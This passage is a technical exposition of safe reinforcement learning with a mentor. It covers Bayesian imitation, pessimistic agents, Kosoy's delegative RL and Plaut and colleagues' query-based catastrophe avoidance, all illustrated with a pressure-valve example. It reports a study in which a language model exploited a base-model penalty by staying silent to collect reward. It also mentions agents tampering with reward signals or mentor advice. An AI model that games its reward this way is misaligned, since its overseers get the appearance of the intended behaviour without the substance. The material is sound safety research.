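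In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule for deterministic models and two actions. It assumes a limit on the total prior weight of dangerous models. The learner acts without querying if all the remaining models agree, or if the models for one action outweigh those for the other by more than this limit. In the second case, removing the dangerous models would not change which side is heavier.

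If the dangerous models have a total weight of at most one in a thousand and the true model has a weight of at least one in a million, the rule needs on the order of 1,000 queries, compared with on the order of a million in the general worst case. Kosoy also assumes that predictions based only on harmless models are safe. Christiano accepted the query count for this simplified case, but thought the dangerous models might outweigh the true one by a factor of 2^100 or more.

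### Choosing α and finding the plausible models

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they offer no general method for estimating w. A developer has to estimate it because it depends on the prior and on which model is true.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how much this choice can matter. They use the same test to select plausible models for a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The filter blocks a proposed action if any selected model gives it a probability of harm above a set limit.

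In a test of the filter, an agent had ten possible actions and up to 25 steps per episode. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α close to 1, the filter rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. At intermediate values, the filter performed much like a simpler one that averaged over all the models. A developer therefore can't just choose a tiny α to be safe, since the agent may then do almost nothing.

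The algorithm is also hard to compute because it needs the weight of every model. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding the kept set is much harder than approximating the weights alone. They suggest training neural networks to estimate these quantities, but how to correct for the networks' errors is an open question.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why an ordinary imitator may not be an adequate substitute. Developers often train a language model for higher reward while penalizing it for departing from a base model that imitates human text. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a 1% chance because it can't rule the action out. The trained model can then take the action 1% of the time without penalty.

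In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral. The teacher learned to say nothing under the looser of two limits on how far it could depart from the base model. Another language model preferred the base model's conversations in 88.7% of comparisons.

The cautious imitator would prevent this kind of exploitation in theory, because it gives no action a higher probability than the mentor does as long as it keeps the true model. But nobody has a practical way to approximate it for language models. An ensemble may help, but Cohen and his co-authors are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

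Realizability is also a problem, because no practical list is likely to contain an exact model of a person. Cohen and colleagues think a good approximation may be enough but do not prove this. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies imitation when no policy in the class matches the mentor's, but its method trains the learner by resetting it to chosen states, which is impossible in a single run.

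### Seeking reward while expecting the worst

The imitator adapts an idea from an earlier reward-seeking agent, which Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. This agent has models of both the environment and the mentor. It selects environment models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a large share of the total weight, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.

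To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one environment model and one mentor model according to their weights and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability tends to zero and that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to favour the better action.

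Plaut and colleagues object that guarantees of this kind cover only the agent's behavior given the history it has actually produced, so they don't account for the harm of having fallen into a trap earlier.

A separate theorem addresses that danger. Suppose nobody has ever opened the valve above a pressure of 0.9. The agent's list includes a model that matches the true environment until someone does, and then gives zero reward forever. No observation so far can distinguish the two. If the agent takes this model into account, opening the valve above 0.9 has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or lets the mentor act.

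The same argument applies to any event simple enough for the model class to detect. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes such an event for the first time, although the mentor may. The pessimism required is extreme. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.001 and the version with the disaster has a hundredth of that. To be 99% sure that the agent avoids the event, the theorem requires it to consider models covering 99.99999% of the weight. The rule also covers harmless new events, so the agent must wait for the mentor to cause those first too.

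*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design and adds a rate of learning. The true rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and could lose L. The agent maximizes its ordinary expected reward and lets a mentor act whenever that expectation falls to −1 or below.

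It also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn from the mentors' actions. For any ε > 0, it falls noticeably short of the best mentor in at most order T^(2/3+ε) of the first T steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that its own choices never trigger a sufficiently simple new event before a mentor does.

In the analysed version, a random handover to the mentors starts with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and lasts ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. If the discount γ is 0.99, a handover around step one million starts about once every 100 steps of independent action and lasts about 230 steps, so the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time. With γ = 0.9, which makes the agent much more short-sighted, they would be in control about 19% of the time.

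## Delegative reinforcement learning: an advisor who avoids traps

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with its best mentor, so their guarantee is weak if every mentor is mediocre. Kosoy uses a stricter standard, the best possible policy, and proves that an agent can approach it with help from a mentor who is safe but not necessarily good. In this setting, called delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can delegate any move to the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, and observe what follows.

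Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, had already studied this arrangement under the name "ask for help". Kosoy adds a regret bound for a single run without resets, in an environment with traps and a finite number of states and actions. Kosoy knew of no earlier bound for a learner that relies on prior knowledge or human help to avoid traps.

The bound uses discounted reward. A reward n rounds ahead counts γ^n times as much as one now. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), or 10,000 rounds when γ = 0.9999. Multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, so a normalized regret of 0.1 means the agent falls short of the best policy by a tenth of the highest conceivable total.

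### What the mentor has to get right

Kosoy makes two assumptions about the mentor, which must hold in every state:

- the mentor never takes an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run;
- the mentor takes an optimal action with a probability above ε.

Kosoy calls such a mentor ε-sane. "Long run" means the limit as γ approaches 1. A sane operator can make many errors on the recoverable valve, because each loses only one unit, a negligible share of the total over a long enough horizon. The operator never sets the all-fatal valve wrongly, because doing so even once lowers the achievable value from 1 to 0 at any horizon.

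Suppose the all-fatal valve has a third setting, half open, which is safe at pressures up to θ but earns only half a unit. The operator is overcautious and at these pressures opens the valve fully one time in ten, and halfway otherwise. This operator is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1 and earns an average of 0.55 units per round at these pressures, where 1 unit is possible.

An agent that always delegated would keep this plant safe but would never earn more than the operator. Kosoy makes the same point with a multi-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards may differ, and no choice has lasting effects. Every option is safe, so even a mentor who chooses at random is sane. Unless all the options are equally good, an agent that always delegates to this mentor loses a fixed share of the reward, no matter how long it runs.

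Oddly, the definition counts blowing up the plant as safe if the plant is certain to break down eventually anyway. Suppose that even with the right settings, the plant has a one in a million chance of breaking down in each round. Its normalized value then tends to zero as the horizon grows, whatever the operator does. Kosoy's bound still holds, but it becomes informative only at horizons much longer than a million rounds, when the plant's fate hardly affects the total.

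### When the agent delegates

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes both the environment and the mentor: how states follow from actions, and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. One of the hypotheses must be true, and each must describe a mentor who is sane in the environment it describes. The agent also knows the reward in each state. It then proceeds as follows:

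1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. It keeps this policy for a fixed interval of m rounds.
2. Before each move, it checks the intended action against all the remaining hypotheses. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
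3. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that every remaining hypothesis allows, and delegates if there are none.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, action a is safe and the mentor always takes it. Under the second, the same is true of b. Suppose the first is true. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the other implies that the mentor would never take the action the agent intends, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes a, which has probability zero under the second hypothesis and so rules it out. The agent then takes a for the rest of the run, having delegated once and lost nothing.

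The agent can do more than copy the operator, as the valve with three settings shows. Suppose θ is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the pressure is 0.5. If θ is 0.4, the operator always shuts the valve at this pressure. If θ is 0.6, the operator opens it fully with probability 10% and halfway with probability 90%. The agent draws the hypothesis that θ is 0.6 and intends to open the valve fully, but the operator would never do this if θ were 0.4, so the agent delegates. The operator opens the valve halfway, which eliminates 0.4. From then on, the agent opens the valve fully at this pressure, although it has never seen the operator do so.

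The operator's choice showed that θ is 0.6, and the hypothesis about the operator implies that both open settings are safe at this pressure. The agent then chooses between them by reward, which plain imitation does not do. The Bayesian imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda takes an action with the lowest probability that any of its models gives it, so it would open the valve fully at most 10% of the time. Kosoy's agent can open it fully every time, as long as every remaining hypothesis gives that action a probability above zero.

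On the ordinary all-fatal valve, only one setting is safe at each pressure, so the agent doesn't need the reward to choose among safe settings. If the operator never errs, the agent delegates exactly when its intended setting is safe under some of the remaining thresholds but unsafe under others. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and a slowly rising pressure, it may therefore delegate up to 999 times, as many as the enumeration algorithm.

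On the recoverable valve, the number of delegations depends on what the agent assumes about the operator. If every hypothesis gives the operator some chance of choosing each setting at every pressure, the agent never delegates and learns θ from its payoffs. If every hypothesis describes an operator who never errs, the agent delegates as often as on the fatal valve, even though its mistakes would be harmless. It does so because it checks whether the operator might take an action, rather than whether the action leads to a trap.

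### How many delegations the agent needs

When the agent delegates an intended action, the hypothesis it is following gives that action a probability above ε, while at least one other hypothesis gives it zero. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, because the agent discards any that fall below η. Observing whether the mentor takes the action therefore yields, on average, information of order ηε. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

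With the explicit constants that the proof gives for this step, the limit for N = 10 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01 is about 6,000 delegations, not counting runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis. The probability that it does so is at most η(N−1), or 9%. If it does, the remaining hypotheses may all allow an action that leads to a trap. Reducing η to 0.001 lowers that bound to 0.9% but raises the limit on delegations to about 60,000.

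The bound on regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is

C · [ηN + κ/m + √((1−γ)m ln N/η) + (1−γ)m ln N · (1/ε + A)/η²],

where A is the number of actions and C is a constant that Kosoy does not specify. From left to right, the terms cover the risk of discarding the truth, changes of plan between intervals, time spent following wrong hypotheses, and delegations.

κ is roughly how many units the agent can lose through a recoverable error. It resembles μ, the recoverability parameter in DAgger's guarantee, but excludes errors that lead into traps. On the all-fatal valve over 10,000 rounds, μ is 10,000, but κ is zero because a working plant always earns one unit per round and a destroyed one always earns nothing. Deeper traps therefore don't weaken Kosoy's bound, since the mentor's choices keep the agent out of them as long as the agent retains the true hypothesis.

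### The rates at 10,000 rounds

Kosoy balances the terms by making η proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4) and the interval m proportional to (1−γ)^(−1/4). The normalized regret is then of order (1−γ)^(1/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is at most of order (1−γ)^(−1/4).

If we ignore the constants, an effective horizon of 10,000 rounds gives a loss of 10% of the reward, or 1,000 units, and ten delegations. At 0.05 units each, the delegations would subtract half a unit. Reducing the loss to 1% requires a horizon of 100 million rounds, with about 100 delegations.

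This regret compares whole runs, so an early fall into a trap counts in full. But a 10% loss could still mean a 10% chance of destroying the plant in the first round, which few operators would accept. As with subconstant regret, the developer has to set η and m for a particular γ, so the improvement comes from planning for a longer run.

The constants make the guarantee much weaker. To cover every hypothesis rather than the average, Kosoy multiplies the bound by N, which gives a normalized regret of at most

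C · N^1.5 · [ln N · (1/ε + A)(κ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

Even for Heaven or Hell, which has two hypotheses, this bound is about 34% of the reward at 10,000 rounds if C is 1, although the agent actually loses nothing. For the 1,000 thresholds on the all-fatal valve, the bound falls below the total reward only when the horizon exceeds about 2 × 10^19 rounds. The bound on the average over the hypotheses grows only as the square root of N, and it falls below the total reward at about 20 million rounds.

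Kosoy's bound depends on the number of hypotheses, N, although Plaut and colleagues describe it as linear in the number of states. Kosoy leaves bounds in terms of states and actions to future work. Counting hypotheses helps if a few of them describe a large environment, because the agent can then act in states it has never visited, but it hurts if the states are mostly unrelated. Suppose each of 20 states has two actions, one of which leads to a trap, and every combination is possible. There are then about a million hypotheses, and N^1.5 is about a billion, but the agent would need at most 20 delegations, one in each state.

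The agent must also update a probability for every hypothesis. Plaut and colleagues note that this is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list. Their own guarantee avoids the calculation, but it compares the agent with the mentor rather than with the best policy.

### Can a person be a sane mentor?

Kosoy's earlier paper, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the stronger assumption that the optimal action is the mentor's most likely choice. In that setting, only the mentor knows what is rewarding. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent see the reward. Once the agent knows which actions are safe, it can find the best one on its own, so the mentor needs to choose a nearly optimal action only occasionally.

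The requirement never to enter a trap is still hard to meet. Suppose the operator accidentally opens the valve above θ once in a million rounds. This operator isn't sane, so no hypothesis on the agent's list is allowed to describe them. If the agent sees the slip, it eliminates every hypothesis under which the action is unsafe. Adding a hypothesis that describes the slips accurately wouldn't help, because it would give the action a positive probability and so wouldn't stop the agent from taking it. In either case, the agent can end up opening the valve above θ whenever that seems profitable.

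A mentor may also be sane only in familiar situations. Kosoy's definition requires sanity in every state, including those that only the agent's own plans would bring about. A plant operator may choose safe settings for years and still choose badly after the controller has half rebuilt the plant. It might help to require both the operator and the controller to maintain a written record of the reasons for each step. An operator taking over a plan would then have an explanation of it, and would be less likely to continue one that made no sense.

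In the 2017 post, Kosoy called the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It also rules out the use that interested Kosoy most, preventing catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. If a disaster can strike at any moment, every delay lowers the achievable long-run value, so a sane mentor would already have to be taking the best course of action.

According to *New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Kosoy's paper, a variant relaxes this requirement and lets the agent prevent catastrophes that its mentor could not. Suppose, for example, that a disaster has a one in ten million chance of striking in each round until someone enters the right 30-digit binary code. The mentor would recognize the code but can only search for it by typing at random, which takes on the order of a billion rounds, so the disaster almost certainly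 comes first. An agent with a list of 1,000 plausible codes can type each one and delete it if the mentor rejects it. This takes about 60,000 rounds, during which the risk of disaster is about 0.6%.

The 2017 post also covers corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the mentor's advice are no longer reliable. According to MIRI, under certain assumptions the agent never lets anyone tamper with either, and even its mentor can't lead it into a corrupt state. The protection against traps also extends to harmful changes the agent might make to itself. These results depend on a mentor who avoids corrupt states, so they would not help if the mentor could be tricked into entering one.

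Michael Cohen raised a different objection in a comment on Kosoy's 2017 post. The proof leaves out states that the agent can't reach from the start, and Cohen suspected that the result therefore applied only to environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. Such environments have no traps. But the proof requires only a path from the start to each state, not a path back. In Heaven or Hell, for example, Hell is a trap even though the agent can reach it from the start.

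Another way to relax the assumption would be to allow a mentor who loses long-run value slowly and keep the agent's behaviour statistically close to the mentor's, so that the agent would also lose value slowly. But the agent has access to the mentor's policy only through its hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues found that staying close to a learned model of a trusted policy is unreliable.

Kosoy's later work still needs a well-behaved mentor. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* pointed out that a newer scheme, timeline-driven delegative reinforcement learning, relies on people with certain good habits, such as giving well-calibrated probabilities of success.

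### Trial runs instead of a mentor's choices

A helper can be useful without knowing which actions are safe. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, by Maillard and colleagues (2019), the learner can ask for a roll-out, which is a trial run of a policy it specifies. Plaut and colleagues explain that the trial starts from the learner's current state. In Heaven or Hell, a trial of each action would show which one leads to reward. For the valve, the helper would need a good simulator or a spare plant, but would not need to know the right settings.

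Maillard and colleagues prove that regret, by their own measure, grows as √T over T rounds in a large class of environments with traps. The trial runs contain on the order of log T steps in total. For 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants, that means a regret of about 100 units and about nine trial steps. In small grid worlds, the method did better than R-max and UCRL, which both explore without help.

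Here the constants include a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues note that this parameter makes both the regret and the number of trial runs linear in T in the worst case. The guarantee therefore weakens as traps become more severe, whereas Kosoy's bound does not depend on their severity.

Both methods assume a finite number of states, so with enough time the learner could ask for help in every one. Plaut and colleagues argue that in practice an agent never encounters exactly the same state twice.

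## From ordinary online learning to avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

An agent that never encounters exactly the same state twice can reuse a mentor's answer only in similar states. Plaut and colleagues develop this idea in two papers. The 2024 paper covers only survival. It leaves open whether an agent that gets a single attempt in an environment with traps can also earn high reward, with both its regret and its number of queries growing sublinearly. The 2025 paper, published in final form in 2026, proves that it can.

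Both papers start from an ordinary online learner, which learns from its mistakes, and add a rule for when to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues summarize the result by saying that a class of policies that is learnable when there is no risk of catastrophe is also learnable when there is, if the agent can ask for help.

### From a product to a sum

The payoff p(x, a) is again the chance of surviving a round, here with action a at input x. Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's. In later versions, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two products instead, which makes a difference when the mentor is poor. If the operator has a 1% chance of surviving the run and the controller has a 0.1% chance, the plain difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but the logarithms differ by 2.3. The logarithmic version requires every payoff to be above zero.

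The proofs use a sum, the total damage, because it is easier to bound than a product. The damage in a round is the mentor's payoff minus the learner's, or zero if the learner does better. The total damage is always at least as large as the regret. For example, if the operator is perfectly safe and the controller takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of destruction in each of 20 rounds, the total damage is 2% and the regret, which is the chance of destruction, is 1.98%.

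### Borrowing an answer from a similar case

Local generalization limits the damage from using an answer that the mentor gave elsewhere. Let π(x) be the mentor's action at input x. The assumption is that for some number L, and for all inputs x and x′,

|p(x, π(x)) − p(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

The graded valve satisfies this with L = 1. Suppose θ is 0.6 and the operator has shut the valve at 0.63. If the controller copies that answer at 0.58, its error destroys the plant with probability 0.02, which is less than the distance of 0.05 between the two pressures. The probability never exceeds the distance, because θ lies between any two pressures at which the operator's answers differ.

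The all-fatal valve violates the assumption. At 0.599 the right setting is "open", and copying the answer from 0.601 is certain to destroy the plant, so L would have to be at least 500. Pairs of pressures closer to θ, with one on each side, would need larger and larger values of L, so no finite L works.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the inputs are represented. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm one. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity, and a better representation would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the representation or L, as long as it can measure how far a new input is from certain earlier ones. But for the all-fatal valve, a suitable representation would have to separate the pressures just below θ from those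 just above it, so its designer would already need to know θ.

When the mentor always chooses the best action, a more familiar condition is enough: the payoff of each fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance. Local generalization then holds with 2L in place of L. At x′, the mentor's action for x′ has at least as high a payoff as its action for x. Between x′ and x, the payoff of each of these actions changes by at most L times the distance, so at x the action for x′ is worse than the action for x by at most 2L times the distance.

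### More sections than queries

Local generalization alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove this in the 2024 paper with a mentor whose answers in one part of the range give no information about its answers in other parts.

We divide the pressures between 0 and 1 into 200 equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide whether "open" or "shut" is the safe setting there. The wrong setting is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it destroys the plant with probability 1/400. The safe setting can therefore change from one section to the next without violating local generalization with L = 1.

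Suppose the controller faces 10,000 uniformly random pressures and can make 100 queries. At least 100 sections never receive a query, and about 5,000 pressures fall in them. The controller can only guess there, so it sets the valve wrongly about 2,500 times, with an average risk of 1/800 each time. These risks add up to a total damage of about 3.1, so the plant has about a 5% chance of surviving, whereas it would certainly have survived under the operator.

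With Q queries and 2Q sections, the same calculation gives a total damage of about T/(32Q), which grows without limit if Q is sublinear in T. The theorem's proof uses more sections, roughly the geometric mean of Q and T, so that it also covers learners that make very few queries. But the number of sections can't be as large as T, because the errors would be too mild. With 10,000 sections, a controller that was wrong in every round would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

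According to the theorem, the worst-case regret of any learner with sublinear queries tends to 1 as T grows, even if the learner is given L and all the pressures in advance. The difficulty comes from the operator's policy, whose complexity grows with the number of sections. The class of all such policies has a VC dimension of 200 in the example, and this rises with T. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn.

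### Inputs that an adversary can only partly control

A class with finite Littlestone dimension is learnable whatever inputs an adversary picks. Thresholds on a continuous range have infinite Littlestone dimension, since an adversary can keep halving the undecided interval. For classes with only finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues limit the adversary to σ-smooth inputs.

A σ-smooth adversary picks a probability distribution for each input instead of the input itself. It can base each distribution on everything that has happened so far, but no region's probability may exceed 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline. With a uniform baseline and σ = 1, the pressures are uniformly random. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can confine them to a hundredth of the range. But its chance of hitting a target one millionth of the range wide is at most one in 10,000, so halving soon stops working.

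### Learning from random queries

The mentor's answers have to replace the feedback that an ordinary online learner gets after every round. A simple way to limit the number of queries is for the agent to query at random, with probability k/T in each round. The learner then updates only in rounds with a query. Plaut and colleagues take this idea from Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors (2005).

The coin doesn't depend on the input, so the queried rounds are a fair sample of the run. If the learner makes at most R mistakes on k rounds with full feedback, its expected number of mistakes over all T rounds is at most RT/k. For example, the halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 candidate thresholds. If it receives an answer in a tenth of the rounds, it makes at most 90 mistakes on average, however long the run.

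The count includes the rounds with a query, because the learner commits to an action before it sees the answer. For a class of VC dimension d with σ-smooth inputs, the expected number of mistakes is of order

(T/k) · (d log T + 1/σ).

Realizability keeps this number low. Without it, the standard bounds on R grow as the square root of the number of rounds, which is too fast for the later steps to give sublinear regret in general.

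### The familiarity test

The learner so far makes few mistakes, but any of them could be severe. Plaut and colleagues therefore check each of its proposals before acting on it:

1. The learner proposes an action for the current input.
2. The agent looks through the inputs that earlier failed this test, and finds the nearest one at which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If that input is farther away than a threshold r, or if there is none, the agent queries the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
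4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.

Suppose r is 0.01 and the controller proposes to open the valve at 0.500. If the nearest stored "open" answer is at 0.480, the controller asks the operator. If the nearest is at 0.495, it opens the valve, even if the operator has also answered "shut" at 0.501. Opening may be wrong, but θ is then between 0.495 and 0.500, so the error destroys the plant with a probability of at most 0.005.

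This gives the central inequality. If the agent acts alone, its action matches the mentor's at some input within a distance of r, so by local generalization the damage is at most Lr. If the proposal agrees with the mentor's action, there is no damage at all. Therefore

total damage ≤ number of mistakes × L × r.

The ordinary learner limits how often the agent is wrong, and the test limits how bad each mistake can be. With 90 expected mistakes, L = 1 and r = 0.001, the agent's chance of destroying the plant is at most 9 percentage points higher than the operator's.

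The learner's guarantee assumes that its proposals take effect, but the mentor sometimes overrules them. Plaut and colleagues therefore run the learner on a simulated history in which every proposal was carried out. They then show that an adversary obeying the same rules could have produced that history, so the guarantee still applies.

The test also adds queries. When the proposal was right but unfamiliar, the new input is more than r away from every earlier input of this kind with the same answer. Only about 1/r points that far apart fit on a line of length one, and about (1/r)^n fit in n dimensions. When the proposal was wrong, the new input may be right next to a stored one with the same answer, so this limit doesn't apply, but there can't be more of these queries than mistakes.

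### Choosing the two parameters

If we leave out constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes is about T/k and the totals are

damage ≈ L · r · T/k, and queries ≈ k + T/k + (1/r)^n.

A smaller r reduces the damage but requires more queries to cover the space. More random queries reduce the number of mistakes. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r to T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of mistakes is then of order T^(1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by r shows that the damage is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), which tends to zero. The number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is sublinear in T.

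The valve has one dimension, so the damage falls as T^(−1/4) and the queries grow as T^(3/4). For the graded variant with uniformly random pressures, L, d and σ are all 1. With all constants set to one, the full bound on damage is (ln T + 1)/T^(1/4). At 10,000 rounds the bound is about 1, so it guarantees nothing. At 100 million rounds it is about 0.19, with on the order of a million queries.

The same inequality allows a better balance between damage and queries. If k is T^(2/3) and r is T^(−2/3), the damage falls as T^(−1/3) and the queries grow only as T^(2/3). The table compares this choice with the theorems in the two papers, in one dimension and with constants set to one. The query figures omit logarithms.

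| Setting | Damage | Queries | Damage at 100 million rounds | Queries at 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 theorem | T^(−1/3) | T^(5/6) | 0.04 | 4.6 million |
| 2025 theorem | T^(−1/4) | T^(3/4) | 0.19 | 1 million |
| 2025 inequality, rebalanced | T^(−1/3) | T^(2/3) | 0.04 | 0.4 million |

None of these settings accounts for the plant's value. Over 100 million rounds, a 19% risk means an expected loss of up to 19 million units, while querying in every round would cost only 5 million. A developer who minimizes the total cost would set k to about 1.6 million and r to about one in 1.6 million. The damage bound is then below 0.1%, or about 76,000 units, and the 3.2 million queries cost another 160,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the best setting costs about 415 units, not much less than the 500 for querying in every round.

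### Hostile pressures and a single threshold

The theorems don't cover thresholds on a continuous range when an adversary fully controls the pressures. For that case, the 2024 paper gives a separate method that doesn't need an online learner.

The controller cuts the range into g equal buckets. It queries the operator at the first pressure in each bucket and reuses the answer for later pressures in that bucket. Once a bucket has been used for T/g rounds, the controller splits it in half, and a half without an answer needs a new query.

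Errors can occur only in the bucket that contains θ. While this bucket has its original length of 1/g, it can produce at most T/g errors, each with a risk of at most 1/g. Each split halves the length and therefore the maximum risk per error. The total damage is at most T/g² · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), or 2T/g². There can be at most g splits, so the controller makes at most about 3g queries.

For 10,000 rounds and g = 1,000, with all constants included, the plant's risk is at most 2% and the controller makes at most 3,000 queries. The expected loss is at most 200 units, and the queries cost at most 150. Querying every time would cost 500 units, and an adversary can force the unanimity rule to do this. When the pressures are random, however, the unanimity rule is far better, since it needs fewer than 20 queries and never errs.

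The method works for any policy on a line that changes its answer a limited number of times, and each change adds at most 2T/g² of damage. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable when the inputs are fully adversarial.

### Intervals, where agreement never comes

With intervals, the unanimity rule has to query in every round if the operator always shuts the valve. Local generalization can avoid most of these queries. Suppose that an error destroys the plant with a probability equal to the distance to the nearest end of the operator's interval, so local generalization holds with L = 1. Suppose also that the learner proposes "shut" until the operator answers "open". With r = 0.01, about 100 answers of "shut" are enough to make "shut" familiar everywhere. After that, the learner makes only the random queries, about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

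If there is in fact an interval 0.01 wide, the controller will at first shut the valve when the pressure falls inside it. One pressure in a hundred falls there, and the controller queries at random in one round out of ten, so it takes about 1,000 rounds on average to discover the interval. By then it has made about ten errors, each with an average risk of 0.0025, for a total damage of about 2.5%. The controller could ignore the narrow intervals still in its version space because errors in a narrow interval are rare and mild.

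If every error is fatal, errors are still rare but no longer mild, and no learner with sublinear queries can succeed. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues again divide the pressure range into sections and randomly choose one in which the valve must be open. With 1,000 sections and 100 queries, the controller has at least a 90% chance of not finding that section. Over 10,000 rounds, at least one pressure will almost certainly fall in it. Shutting the valve there destroys the plant, but if the controller opens the valve in any section it hasn't asked about, it has at most about a one in 900 chance of being right.

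The class of intervals has a VC dimension of only 2, so limiting the complexity of the mentor's policy is not enough. An assumption is also needed to connect the mentor's answers to how bad a mistake would be on other inputs. Plaut and colleagues suggest that Bayesian inference might replace local generalization, but they avoid Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute.

### From survival to reward

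So far, an adversary has supplied the inputs, and the only goal has been to avoid catastrophe. In an MDP, the agent's own actions affect its later states, and it also has to earn reward. The 2025 paper proves that the same algorithm also works in MDPs, unchanged.

The paper compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent loses the reward of every later round, for a regret of T−1. Local generalization now applies to the transitions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probability that the next state lands in any given set changes by at most L times the distance between the two states.

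The proof splits the regret into two parts:

- The agent may take worse actions than the mentor would in the same states. It loses at most one unit per mistake in this way.
- The agent may be in worse states than the mentor would have reached. Each mistake shifts the distribution of the next state by at most Lr. These shifts add up to at most the total damage, so in any round the agent's expected reward is lower by at most that amount.

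Together these give

regret ≤ number of mistakes + T × total damage.

With the 2025 paper's settings, the damage is subconstant, of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the regret is sublinear, of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out logarithms.

Adding up the shifts is justified because the agent never observes payoffs. Its behaviour doesn't depend on them, so the damage bound holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues then define the "payoff" in each round as the probability that the next state falls in a set of their choice, which turns the bound on damage into a bound on how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's.

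A guarantee about survival can imply one about reward if it covers every possible kind of catastrophe, because the algorithm then has to stay close to the mentor in all respects. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment doesn't ensure high reward there, since an agent could survive by doing nothing useful.

It also means that the agent, unlike Kosoy's, is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor. An overcautious operator who keeps the valve half open most of the time would teach the controller to do the same. In exchange, the number of states can be infinite, and nobody has to list the possible environments.

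### The link with imitation learning

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues write that their model resembles active learning and imitation learning, but that they know of no direct technical implications. Yet the step with random queries is a standard result about active online learning. The remark better fits methods like CAL, which query where the remaining rules disagree, while the random queries here ignore what the learner already knows. Querying by disagreement would reduce the number of queries from T^(3/4) to order log T on thresholds with random pressures, but it wouldn't always help on intervals.

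The regret bound here has the same form as DAgger's guarantee in imitation learning, which multiplies the expected number of disagreements with the mentor by μ, the largest loss from one wrong action. Compared with the mentor's action, a wrong action that passes the familiarity test raises the probability of a trap by at most Lr. A trap loses at most the reward of the remaining rounds, so the loss from one mistake is at most about TLr.

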